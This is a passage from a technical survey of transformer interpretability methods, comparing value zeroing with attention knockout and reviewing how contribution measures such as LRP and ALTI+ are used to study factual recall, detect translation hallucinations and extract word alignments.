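2. Choose a token j and set its value vector to zero in every head. Keep all queries, keys and attention weights.
3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including the residual connections, the normalizations and the feed-forward network. This gives a new output vector x̃_i^¬j at each position i.
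4. Score the pair by the cosine distance between the two outputs, C_ij = 1 − cos(x̃_i, x̃_i^¬j).
5. Repeat for every token.

Value zeroing produces a token-to-token matrix for each layer. It removes the same contribution vectors that the norm-based analysis measures, but then runs the rest of the layer instead of approximating it or leaving it out.

Deleting the token's vector from the layer's input would also shift attention among the other tokens, so Mohebbi and colleagues don't do this. The residual connection preserves the token's own vector, so C_jj measures only what the token adds by attending to itself.

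The choice of distance made little difference in their experiments on BERT. Euclidean distance, cosine distance corrected for outlier entries, and a measure based on Spearman correlation all gave the same pattern across layers. They suggest this is because the method compares each vector with an altered version of itself, not with other tokens' vectors.

For a text of n tokens, value zeroing recomputes every layer n times, which takes about as much work as n extra runs of the model. With 128 tokens in BERT-base, it requires 1,536 layer computations. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) calls the method computationally heavy for this reason. We need much less computation if we only want the scores for one position, such as a masked word. We can subtract each token's contribution vector from the attention output at that position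 and pass the n results through the rest of the layer. This takes about as much feed-forward computation as one ordinary run.

### Attention knockout

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout to study how language models retrieve facts. The method stops position i from attending to position j by setting the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax in every head, just as decoders mask later positions. The weight from i to j becomes zero, and the softmax distributes all the attention among the remaining positions.

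Attention knockout blocks a connection in several neighbouring layers at once and measures the relative change in the probability of the model's original prediction. Value zeroing usually measures the change in an internal vector instead.

Geva and colleagues write that value zeroing has effectively the same blocking effect as knockout. Both methods stop position i from receiving j's value vector in that layer, but they produce different outputs.

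### How the two outputs differ

Let y = Σ_k α_k f(x_k) be a head's output at one position. Zeroing token j's value vector removes one term and leaves the rest alone:

y_zero = y − α_j f(x_j)

Knockout removes the same term, but the other weights now sum to only 1 − α_j. The softmax scales them up to sum to 1 again, so

y_knock = (y − α_j f(x_j)) / (1 − α_j)

The knockout output therefore points in the same direction as the zeroing output but is longer by a factor of 1/(1 − α_j). This factor is about 1.05 for a token with 5% of the attention and 100 for a token with 99%.

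The three-token example, with an original output of (0.37, 0.5), gives these results:

| Token removed | Attention weight | Output after zeroing | Output after knockout | Change from zeroing | Change from knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (0.3, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.67) | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (−0.03, 0.3) | (−0.04, 0.38) | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0.47, 0.2) | (0.52, 0.22) | 0.32 | 0.32 |

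The last two columns give the Euclidean length of the change. The methods nearly agree on tokens 2 and 3, but zeroing ranks token 1 last and knockout ranks it first.

Subtracting the original output from each formula shows why. Zeroing changes the output by −α_j f(x_j), while knockout changes it by

α_j (y − f(x_j)) / (1 − α_j)

Zeroing has no effect when the token's transformed value vector is zero, whereas knockout has no effect when that vector equals the head's output, because the remaining tokens then average to the same vector. A token can therefore contribute a large part of the output and still score zero by knockout.

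### What the residual connection and normalization do

If a layer had one head, no biases and no residual connection, the difference would disappear, because neither layer normalization nor cosine distance depends on a vector's length.

The residual connection makes the length matter. Suppose the incoming vector in the three-token example is (2, 0). The sum is originally (2.37, 0.5). Zeroing token 1 changes it to (2.3, 0.5), which rotates it by only 0.4 degrees. Knockout changes it to (3, 1.67), which rotates it by 17 degrees. Normalization removes the difference in length but not in direction. A longer incoming vector makes both rotations smaller.

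With several heads, knockout can change the direction of their summed output even before the model adds the residual vector. Each head gives token j a different weight, so knockout enlarges each head's output by a different factor.

In models that normalize before each sublayer, the enlarged output goes into the residual stream without normalization.

The difference is greatest for attention sinks, because of their large weights. Geva and colleagues found that stopping the last position from attending to the first one greatly lowered the prediction's probability, whichever token was there. They attribute this to a positional bias in GPT-like models. The formula suggests a mechanism. If the first token receives 90% of a head's attention, blocking attention to it makes every other token's contribution to the head's output ten times as large.

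### How GPT models recall a fact

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject, the other words express the relation, and the correct continuation is "Apple". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for the largest GPT-2 model (48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers). For each layer, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject or to the relation in a window of layers around that layer (nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J).

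Blocking the relation had its largest effect in earlier layers, where it lowered the prediction's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, in middle to upper layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject later.

Part of the 60% comes from the first-token effect, because the subject often stands at the start of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues left the connection to the first position open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%, but the order of the two stages remained the same.

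They also blocked the last position's attention to all of the subject's tokens except one. The prediction usually survived if the last position could still read the final subject token, and lost 50% to 100% of its probability if it couldn't. In a decoder, the final subject token is the only one that can attend to the whole name.

This token's vector was converted into a score for each token in the vocabulary to show what it contained. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after common words were removed. Setting the outputs of early feed-forward layers to zero at that position, ten layers at a time, reduced this share in layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

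A third set of experiments were designed to find the step that selects the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose highest-scoring word was the model's final prediction. This figure fell to 30.2% when the subject was blocked and to 31.5% when the relation was blocked. It was 44.4% when only the final subject token and the last position itself were available.

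Geva and colleagues conclude that early feed-forward layers add facts about the subject to its last token, the relation then reaches the last position, and attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right fact. If so, the relation acts partly by influencing what the last position reads from the subject. Knockout can detect this effect because the model recomputes all later queries.

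The first of these steps may not hold for all decoders. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of whole attention and feed-forward modules. In Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more to recall at the last subject token than feed-forward layers did.

### Homophones in speech recognition

Written French marks the plural on nouns and verbs, but spoken French usually doesn't. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), "livres" sounds the same as the singular "livre", so a speech recognition model has to rely on "les" to spell it. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 such recordings to find where models use the cue. The models transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word correctly in every recording.

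The tokens in a speech encoder are short slices of audio, about 19 per word in these recordings. The researchers zeroed the value vectors of all the cue's slices at once and averaged the resulting change over the slices of the ambiguous word.

In XLSR-53, which has only an encoder, the cue contributed most in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. Whisper-medium has an encoder and a decoder. In its encoder, the cue's score was hardly higher than in a copy with random weights, apart from a slight rise in a few of the last layers. The decoder relied mainly on the written cue word it had already produced, and much less on the cue's sound.

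Two other experiments support this contrast. The researchers trained classifiers to tell singular from plural using the vector of the ambiguous word. In XLSR-53, accuracy rose sharply around layer 10. In Whisper-medium's encoder, it jumped at layer 20, one of the layers where the cue's score had risen. (The test says little about the decoders, where accuracy was very high even with random weights, probably because the written form gives the answer away.)

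They then replaced the cue's audio with silence. The encoder-only models became much less confident in the correct spelling, while the Whisper models' confidence hardly changed. Replacing the written cue with an unknown-word symbol did make the Whisper models much less confident.

This experiment silenced the audio of "les" but left the transcribed word in place. It shows that Whisper no longer needs the audio of the cue once it has transcribed the word, though it presumably needed that audio to transcribe it.

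### Competing cues

The French sentences each have a single cue, but Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) studied texts with several cues in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*. The texts were short Wikipedia biographies containing two to six words that indicate a person's gender, such as a first name, "actress" or "she". The model had to predict the last pronoun, and they analysed only the texts for which it chose the right gender.

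In BERT, value zeroing gave the earliest cues the highest scores, starting in the middle layers. In GPT-2, the latest cues scored highest, with a peak near the end of the network. Training the models further on the task strengthened both tendencies. The first cue was normally a name, so the researchers repeated the test with "he" or "she" in its place and found the same pattern.

A high score shows that a cue shaped the vector at the pronoun's position, but not that the prediction depended on it. Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore also measured each cue's effect on the correct pronoun's probability. They replaced the cue's value vector with one from a version of the text in which every cue had the opposite gender, rather than with zero. This value patching also leaves the attention weights in the patched layer unchanged. The probability fell most when they patched the first cue in BERT and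 later cues in GPT-2. When there were only two cues, however, the first mattered more in GPT-2. This is as we would expect, since the two were usually a first name and a surname, and surnames rarely indicate gender.

The agreement between the two methods makes the contrast between these models more credible, but both assign importance to positions rather than words. When GPT-2 reaches the fourth cue, that position's vector may already contain gender information from the first three. If so, the patched vector carries the reversed information, because the researchers had reversed all the cues in its source text. The high scores for late cues could therefore partly reflect information from earlier words.

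### Knockout in multimodal models

Several studies from 2026 use knockout on models that combine text and images. *Back to the Question* (2026) applies it to errors that arise when distracting images accompany a question. In one condition, it blocks attention from all text after the last image to the distracting images in layers 9 to 17, and counts how many errors disappear. A successful knockout here improves the answer, which damage to the model alone would be unlikely to do consistently.

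*From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) blocks attention to the image tokens of one class of object. It then uses linear classifiers, trained beforehand on each layer, to measure how well the model's internal vectors still indicate which object each part of the image belongs to. The classifiers stay fixed, so any change in their output comes from the blocked attention.

*VLA-Trace* (2026) studies models that turn images and written instructions into a robot's actions. In one experiment, it blocks attention from the action positions to the instruction. It applies this knockout to a single layer, a window of layers and the whole model, because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual connections.

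### Zero is an unusual value

After value zeroing, the remaining attention weights sum to less than 1, which never happens in a model with an ordinary softmax. A zero vector may also be far from any value vector that the model normally produces. Cunningham and Cirone found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B share a direction, so their average isn't zero. Part of the measured change may therefore come from the unusual output rather than from the missing information.

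Suppose a feminine cue has the transformed value vector (5, 1) and its masculine counterpart has (5, −1). The first entry is shared, and the second marks gender. If the cue has an attention weight of 0.2, zeroing its vector changes the output by (−1, −0.2), mostly in the shared entry. Patching, which replaces the feminine vector with the masculine one, changes the output by (0, −0.4). Patching therefore isolates the gender information better, but it requires a suitable counterpart for the word, and its score measures only the difference between those two words.

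The average value vector is another possible replacement. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged models by setting weights to zero, and tested the average weight as an alternative. The two had nearly the same effect on next-word probabilities, with a median difference of about 2%. This result doesn't carry over to value vectors, because the average weight was already very close to zero.

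Knockout avoids the problem of weights that sum to less than 1, since the output remains a weighted average of real value vectors. But blocking a sink can make a head that normally contributes almost nothing contribute a lot, which may be just as unusual for the later layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) deals with this by blocking attention to every token except the first and the current one. The first token can then absorb the freed attention, as it normally does when a head contributes little, and the model stays closer to its usual behaviour.

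### Redundant tokens hide one another

Removing one token at a time can hide the importance of tokens with similar contributions, as with the film review that contains "superb" twice. Suppose two cues each contribute (2, 0) and the residual vector is (0, 1), so the sum is (4, 1). Removing either cue leaves (2, 1), a cosine distance of 0.02 from the original sum. Removing both leaves (0, 1), a distance of 0.76, which is about 30 times as large.

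In the biographies, any one cue is enough to determine the pronoun. A low score for a middle cue therefore doesn't show that BERT doesn't use it, since the other cues may be enough without it. Zeroing groups of cues would test this, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with text length.

Knockout can similarly miss a position's contribution. If two positions hold the same information, the last position can still get it from one when the other is blocked, and redistributing the attention makes this easier.

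### From one layer to the whole model

Layers can also compensate for one another. In GPT-2, blocking the relation in a single layer caused no significant change in the prediction, but blocking it in nine neighbouring layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. Adding up the single-layer effects would have suggested that the relation hardly mattered. Geva and colleagues infer that the model processes this information over several layers.

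Information about the subject can reach the last position even when knockout blocks attention between them over a window of layers. It may have arrived in an earlier layer or come through another position. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and argue that a connection is still critical if removing it harms the prediction. They are right, but the leakage means that knockout is better at showing that a connection matters than at showing that it doesn't.

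Wider windows reduce the leakage but disrupt the model more. Geva and colleagues found that the fall in probability grew with window size, which they expected because blocking more connections prevents the model from processing the prompt properly. The order of the two stages stayed the same across the window sizes they tried, from 1 to 21 layers, except with single-layer windows in GPT-2. The locations of the peaks are therefore more informative than their heights.

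Value zeroing measures each layer separately, always starting from the original inputs. Mohebbi and colleagues combine the layers by rollout to get scores for the whole model. Rollout doesn't show when two layers provide the same information, because neither layer's score changes when the other is blocked. Scaling each row of scores to sum to 1 also hides how much a layer mixes overall, because a layer in which no token matters much gets the same total as one in which several do.

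An alternative is to zero a token's value vectors in every layer during a single run, as Cunningham and Cirone did in their silencing experiment. This measures an effect on the whole model, but it no longer keeps the attention pattern fixed, because zeroing the values in one layer changes the next layer's inputs and therefore its queries, keys and attention weights.

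## How much a translation depends on the source and on the words already written

A translation model generates one token at a time, based on the source sentence and the target prefix, which consists of the tokens it has already generated. A model that relies too little on the source can hallucinate, producing a fluent translation whose content is unrelated to the source.

In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention weights can't show how much a prediction depends on the source relative to the prefix (the words already written). The weights always sum to 1 over the source tokens alone, however little the source contributes. Information from the prefix reaches the same position through the decoder's self-attention and the residual connection. Comparing the two contributions requires a measure that divides a single total between them.

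### Relevance with a fixed total

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the older method behind AttnLRP. LRP starts with the logit of the predicted token and passes it backward through the network as relevance. If neuron j has relevance R_j, each neuron i that feeds into it receives

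R_i←j = v_ij R_j, with Σ_i v_ij = 1

Because the fractions sum to 1, the total relevance stays the same at every step, which is called the conservation rule. In each decoder layer, some relevance passes to the encoder and eventually reaches the source tokens. The rest ends at the prefix tokens. Dividing both amounts by the logit gives a source share and a prefix share that sum to 1.

Many choices of v_ij satisfy this rule. Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions, so three inputs that add 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron receive 75%, 25% and 0%. This keeps the shares between 0 and 1 even when contributions nearly cancel, but a token that lowers the prediction gets no share. The researchers also tried giving negative contributions equal weight, but rejected this because the resulting maps didn't look reasonable, which is a judgment of plausibility rather than faithfulness. For the softmax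 and layer normalization, they use a linear approximation around the zero vector.

### How the source share changes

Voita and colleagues trained English–French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged the shares over 1,000 pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens.

The source share falls as the translation gets longer. Some decline would occur even if every token contributed equally. With 20 source tokens, the source share would fall from 95% at the second target token to 48% at the 23rd. But the growing number of target tokens doesn't explain the sharp drop at the end-of-sentence token.

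The source share also depends on the content of the prefix. When the researchers replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated French sentence, the source share fell sharply at all positions, even after a single wrong token. The share was higher with prefixes the model had generated than with prefixes from human translations, possibly because the model's translations are simpler.

Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source tokens. During training on 1 million pairs, the source share fell, then rose, then fell again slightly. Most of the change came early, and the contributions were close to their final values after about 20,000 batches.

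Changing the training method helps check the measure. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during training, which makes the prefix less reliable, raised the source share. Doing the same to the source tokens lowered the share when the model later received random prefixes. Minimum risk training, in which the model learns from its own complete translations, produced the highest source share after random prefixes. Earlier work had found that this training also reduces hallucinations.

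### ALTI+: shares within a layer and across layers

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduces ALTI+, which extends ALTI to encoder-decoder models. ALTI scores contributions by their closeness to the output.

In a decoder layer, self-attention first combines the vectors at the prefix positions. The cross-attention block receives the result through its residual connection and adds a contribution from each source position. ALTI's score divides the block's output among these source contributions and the residual vector. ALTI+ then divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens according to their self-attention scores.

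Suppose two source positions receive 30% and 10%, and the residual receives 60%. If two prefix tokens account for 25% and 75% of the self-attention output, the residual's 60% is divided into 15% for the first token and 45% for the second. The source share for this layer is then 40%, and the prefix share is 60%.

From the second layer on, the vectors at the prefix positions already contain material from the source. ALTI+ therefore updates the source shares layer by layer:

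R_l = P_l R_(l−1) + S_l E

P_l contains the contributions of the prefix positions in layer l, and S_l contains those of the source positions. E traces the encoder's outputs back to the source tokens. In the first layer, R_1 = S_1 E. Multiplying only the P matrices gives the final prefix shares.

If the source supplies 20% at every position in every layer, its share is 20% after one layer, 36% after two, 74% after six and 93% after twelve. The share depends on the number of layers as well as the balance within each one, so comparing source shares between models of different depth is risky.

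ALTI+ omits the decoder's feed-forward layers and stops before the model computes its word probabilities. It therefore gives the same shares for every candidate word, whereas LRP starts from the logit of one particular word.

### What ALTI+ found

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to a six-layer German–English model and to M2M, a 418-million-parameter model that translates between 100 languages. In the encoders, a source token contributed 41% of the final vector at its own position in the German–English model and over 47% in M2M. Brunner and colleagues found about 10% in BERT, but they used gradients, so the difference may come partly from the method.

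In the decoder, cross-attention often concentrates on the source's end-of-sentence token, whose value vectors are close to zero. In almost every layer of the German–English model, the residual connection contributed more when this token received more attention. The token seems to act as an attention sink, shrinking the other source tokens' contributions. An attention map can therefore show a word attending entirely to the source even when the source contributes almost nothing to it.

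Using LRP, Voita and colleagues found instead that the source's end-of-sentence token contributed more to the translation than any other source token. The results may differ because LRP passes relevance through the softmax, so it can count a token's effect on the attention weights as part of its contribution, while ALTI+ holds those weights fixed. But the studies also used different models and languages, so the cause is uncertain.

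The source share in M2M was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data affects the model like a corrupted prefix, though they call for further research. Word structure could also contribute, because Zulu and Xhosa have many long words that a tokenizer splits into several pieces, and the later pieces may depend heavily on the earlier ones.

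### A low source share as a warning sign

Ferrando and colleagues first tested artificial hallucinations. They inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix and selected cases where a reasonable translation became almost unrelated to the reference. The source share fell sharply in these cases.

Researchers then examined individual words in real translations. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which presents Meta's NLLB translation models, describes a translation from Wolof in which the word "idiots" has no counterpart in the source. ALTI+ attributed 35% of that word to the source. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) applied ALTI+ to translations into 164 languages. In 84% of the languages with toxic translations, the median source share differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic translations. But toxic words can also come from ordinary mistranslations, so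 this is only indirect evidence about hallucination.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on hallucinations that a German–English model had produced without deliberate disturbance. Their dataset, from earlier work by Guerreiro and colleagues, contains 3,415 human-labelled translations, of which 323 are hallucinations and 1,044 have less severe errors. The detector uses ALTI+ to compute the source share for each target token, then averages it over the translation.

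The main baseline was sequence log-probability, the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its translation. The other detectors use separate models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LASER and LaBSE compare the meanings of the two sentences, and XNLI estimates whether each sentence implies the other. The table gives AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a hallucination as more suspicious than another translation, and precision, the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of them:

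| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |

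The source share detects fully detached translations well. In these, no content comes from the source. Its precision on them is more than twice that of log-probability and close to that of LaBSE. On all hallucinations together, LaBSE and XNLI do clearly better, and the source share's precision of 12.5% is only slightly above the 9.5% we would get by flagging every translation. Averaging over all tokens probably hides hallucinations that affect only part of a sentence.

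The dataset may also put the older methods at a disadvantage. Guerreiro and colleagues chose translations that ten existing detection methods had flagged as suspicious, so many of the correct translations in the dataset are ones those methods had flagged wrongly.

Dale and colleagues also used the source share to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence and kept the one with the highest share. On 200 sentences, this raised the percentage of correct translations from 20% to 49%. Choosing by COMET-QE gave 54%, and by LaBSE 56%. All three methods reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

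### More languages and individual words

The advantage over log-probability did not hold across languages. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) collected human labels for translations by an NLLB model in 18 directions. *OTTAWA* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, gives the total as 2,865 examples. Sequence log-probability was the most reliable of the model's internal signals for detecting hallucinated sentences. BLASER-QE, an external quality estimator, matched the best methods for languages with a lot of training data and beat them for other languages.

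For individual words, however, ALTI+ did better than log-probability, and combining the two did better still. ALTI+ was also the best method for detecting sentences with omissions. For that task, the researchers reversed the calculation to measure how much the model used each source token over the whole translation. A source word that contributes little to any target word may be missing from the translation.

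HalOmi also shows the risk of using attention instead of contributions. A detector that flagged unusual cross-attention patterns had performed well on the German–English data but was close to chance at finding hallucinations in HalOmi.

### Hallucinations that still use the source

A model can rely heavily on the source and still hallucinate. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) altered English sentences by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting a token. They compared 2,200 resulting Chinese hallucinations with the translations of the unaltered sentences. Using the same version of LRP as Voita and colleagues, they found that the source share was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations.

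The most important source words normally change as a translation progresses, but in the hallucinations the model kept relying on the same few words, often near the start of the sentence. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing the source contributions of neighbouring segments of the translation.

They then trained a small classifier on such patterns and tested it on natural hallucinations. Its AUC was 91.4 for German–English and 96.5 for English–Chinese. With attention weights instead of LRP scores, the AUC was only 70.1 and 68.6. Without the measure of how static the contributions were, the LRP classifier's AUC fell to 76.6 and 80.0.

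The conflict with earlier results may be partly due to where the disturbance occurs. Voita et al. and Ferrando et al. disturbed the prefix, while Xu et al. disturbed the source. Xu et al. did not report the total source share for their natural hallucinations, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that fully detached translations in the German–English dataset usually have a low share. But it does show that hallucinations can occur without a low source share.

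### Translation with language models

A decoder-only language model processes the source and the translation as one sequence, using the same self-attention for both (*Beyond Decoder-only*, 2025). The attention weights therefore divide one total between source and prefix, but they still don't account for the lengths of the value vectors or the residual connection. The prompt can also contain instructions and example translations, whose shares must be measured separately.

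Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI to Llama-2 7B and to Tower, a version of it trained further on translation. They used prompts with five example translations. In Tower, the source sentence contributed most throughout the translation. The share from the words already written grew as the translation got longer, and the source's share fell near the end, as in encoder-decoder models.

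Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. Position alone can't explain this, because an instruction at the start of the prompt contributed little. In the models not trained on parallel texts, the first example often contributed most even when the last example contained the test sentence and its correct translation.

A low source share predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 97.3 for Tower from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian, but only 52.3 for Llama-2 from English to Russian. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example translation, while Llama-2's were not. The measure may therefore detect copying from the prompt better than hallucination in general. The hallucination labels came from another language model, not from human annotators.

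More recent studies provide less information about the exact balance. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) used AttnLRP to study how Qwen 2.5 72B handles gender-neutral translation. The source tokens always contributed most, so the researchers excluded them to compare the other parts of the prompt. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found a similar shift in ordinary text continuation, where the prompt dominates early and the generated text gains influence later.

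### Speech translation

Speech translation still relies heavily on attention weights. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared cross-attention weights with scores from feature-attribution methods and found that the weights captured only about half of the relevance of the input audio. Even for the encoder's output, which is the direct input to cross-attention, the weights captured at most 52% to 75% of the relevance.

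*Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) uses cross-attention to decide when a system should translate while someone is still speaking. If the next word attends mainly to the latest audio, the system waits for more. Cross-attention weights can express this comparison between parts of the source. But they sum to 1 even for a word that the model predicts mostly from the words already written, so the rule can't identify words that hardly depend on the audio.

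### Correct words with a low source share

Some correct words depend mainly on the prefix. In a Spanish–English example from Ferrando and colleagues, "for" relies on "thanks", and "into" relies on "introducing". The end-of-sentence token is an even clearer case. Every complete translation needs one, but its source share is especially low in the English–French models.

The source can still influence such a word indirectly. If the model writes "thanks" because of the source, and "thanks" then leads to "for", both LRP and ALTI+ assign that influence to the prefix. A low source share therefore means only that the source added little directly at this step. The word might still not have appeared with a different source sentence.

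A translation with hallucinated words can have the same average source share as a faithful one. One English sentence in HalOmi calls Newt Gingrich a former "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish translation expands "House" to "Cámara de Representantes" ("House of Representatives"). Annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated because the source doesn't contain it, although it is factually correct and a natural continuation. The translation's average source share was 0.64, the same as for a faithful translation of another sentence.

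Dale and colleagues compared each word's log-probability given the source with its log-probability given an empty source. For languages with a lot of training data, the difference detected hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability did. But if a word is predictable from the prefix alone, the difference will be small whether or not the source supports the word. Telling whether the source supports such a word requires checking the word's meaning against the source.

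Comparing each word with others of the same kind would help. *TPA* (2025), which studies answers based on retrieved documents, points out that a large feed-forward contribution may be normal for a function word but suspicious for a name. The same reasoning applies to a low source share. Position matters too, because the source share normally falls as the translation proceeds. This may be why ALTI+ tends to focus on the ends of sentences when detecting hallucinated words in HalOmi.

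Even for names, we can't tell from a share which input determined the word. In the Spanish–English example, "Williams" relies partly on "Mr." in the prefix, which makes a surname likely, but the source determines which surname.

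## Extracting word alignments from translation models

Word alignment links the words of a sentence to their counterparts in its translation, so unlike a source share, it shows which source word a target word translates. People have marked these links by hand for several language pairs, so researchers can compare contribution scores with human annotations that don't depend on the model.

### Alignment error rate

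The practice is older than neural translation. Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, scored statistical aligners by comparing their links with a reference alignment. The usual measure is the alignment error rate (AER). Annotators mark sure links, which a correct alignment must contain, and sometimes possible links, which are acceptable but optional. If A is the set of links that a method proposes, S the set of sure links, and P the set of all acceptable links including the sure ones, then

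AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count the links in a set. An alignment scores 0 if it contains every sure link and nothing outside P. Some datasets have no possible links, such as the one in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026). AER is then 1 minus F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

When "Er hat das Haus gekauft" is translated as "He bought the house", the sure links are He–Er, bought–gekauft, the–das and house–Haus, and bought–hat is a possible link. Suppose a method proposes He–Er, bought–hat, the–das and house–das. Two of its four links are sure and three are either sure or possible, so its AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4), or 37.5%. Without a link for "house", its AER would be 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 4), or about 29%, because a wrong link raises AER more than a missing one.

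### Two ways to read the decoder

Human annotators link source words to words in a particular reference translation, and a model's own translation would most likely differ from it, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) points out. Researchers therefore feed the reference translation into the decoder word by word (forced decoding). At each step, they pick the source word with the highest score in one layer's cross-attention.

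At that step, the decoder reads one target word and predicts the next. For example, when translating "ein Schüler", it reads "a" and should then predict "student". We can link the highest-scoring source word to either the output word, "student", or the input word, "a".

Kobayashi and colleagues tried both in 2020. They trained a German–English model with six layers and four heads per layer on European Parliament proceedings, repeating the training from five random starting points. They then extracted alignments using either the attention weights or the norm-based score (the length of a source word's contribution vector). The average AER for the best layer was:

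| Score | Link to the output word | Link to the input word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norm-based score | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Two widely used statistical aligners, fast_align and GIZA++, score 28.4 and 21.0. The best norm-based result falls between them.

The norm-based score gives a lower AER than attention weights in both columns, but shifting the links by one position reduces AER more. Starting from attention weights, the shift lowers AER by 17.9 points, and switching to norms then lowers it by another 4.8. In the reverse order, switching to norms lowers it by 6.3 points and the shift lowers it by another 16.4.

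Norms helped more when Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer. For input words, AER fell from 38.7 with weights to 26.3 with norms, an improvement of 12.4 points, compared with 10.6 from the shift. However, the weight-based results varied widely between these models, with a standard deviation of 8.9.

### Why early layers follow the input word

The decoder's vector at each position starts as the embedding of the word it has just read, and the layers gradually turn it into a prediction of the next word. The query in an early layer therefore mostly reflects the input word. In the four-head models, layer 2 aligned input words best, while layer 4 or 5 aligned output words best.

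Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, tested this explanation by training small networks to recover words from the decoder's vectors. The networks identified more than 98% of the input words from any layer, but at most 83.5% of the output words.

The output word has another disadvantage, because the decoder computes its attention before predicting that word. If two correct translations of a sentence diverge at some step, the attention weights at that step are the same for both, even if the two next words translate different source words. In forced decoding, the model may also predict a different word from the one in the reference, whereas the input word is always the reference word.

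*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) had earlier compared a German–English model's attention with fast_align's links and found that all the alignment points seemed to be off by one position.

Shifted attention, the method of Chen and colleagues, links the source word with the highest attention weight to the input word. It doesn't use vector lengths. From German to English, the shift lowered AER from 33.3 to 20.9. They also combined the alignments of two models that translate in opposite directions, which gave these results:

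| Language pair | Unshifted attention | Shifted attention | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 28.1 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| French–English | 16.0 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Romanian–English | 30.9 | 23.9 | 26.0 |
| Chinese–English | 28.9 | 20.2 | 18.5 |

The better alignments also improved translation when the model had to use given dictionary translations for certain source words. This task requires knowing which source word the model has just translated. From German to English, the translations scored 33.7 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) with unshifted attention and 34.3 with shifted attention.

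Raw weights in this study gave a lower AER (20.9) than norms did in the study by Kobayashi and colleagues (25.0). But unshifted weights also did much better in this study than in theirs, 33.3 against 47.7, although both groups used the same model design and training corpus. The studies must differ in some other way, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them.

### What the vector lengths correct

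Kobayashi and colleagues may have handled the source's end-of-sentence token, which often receives heavy attention, differently from earlier studies. They kept it as a candidate and treated any word linked to it as unaligned, whereas they suspect that earlier studies left it out.

They attribute the advantage of norms mainly to tokens such as the end-of-sentence token. When alignments are extracted from attention weights and this token has the largest weight, the target word gets no link. The token's value vector is short, so its norm-based score is low and a real source word can rank first.

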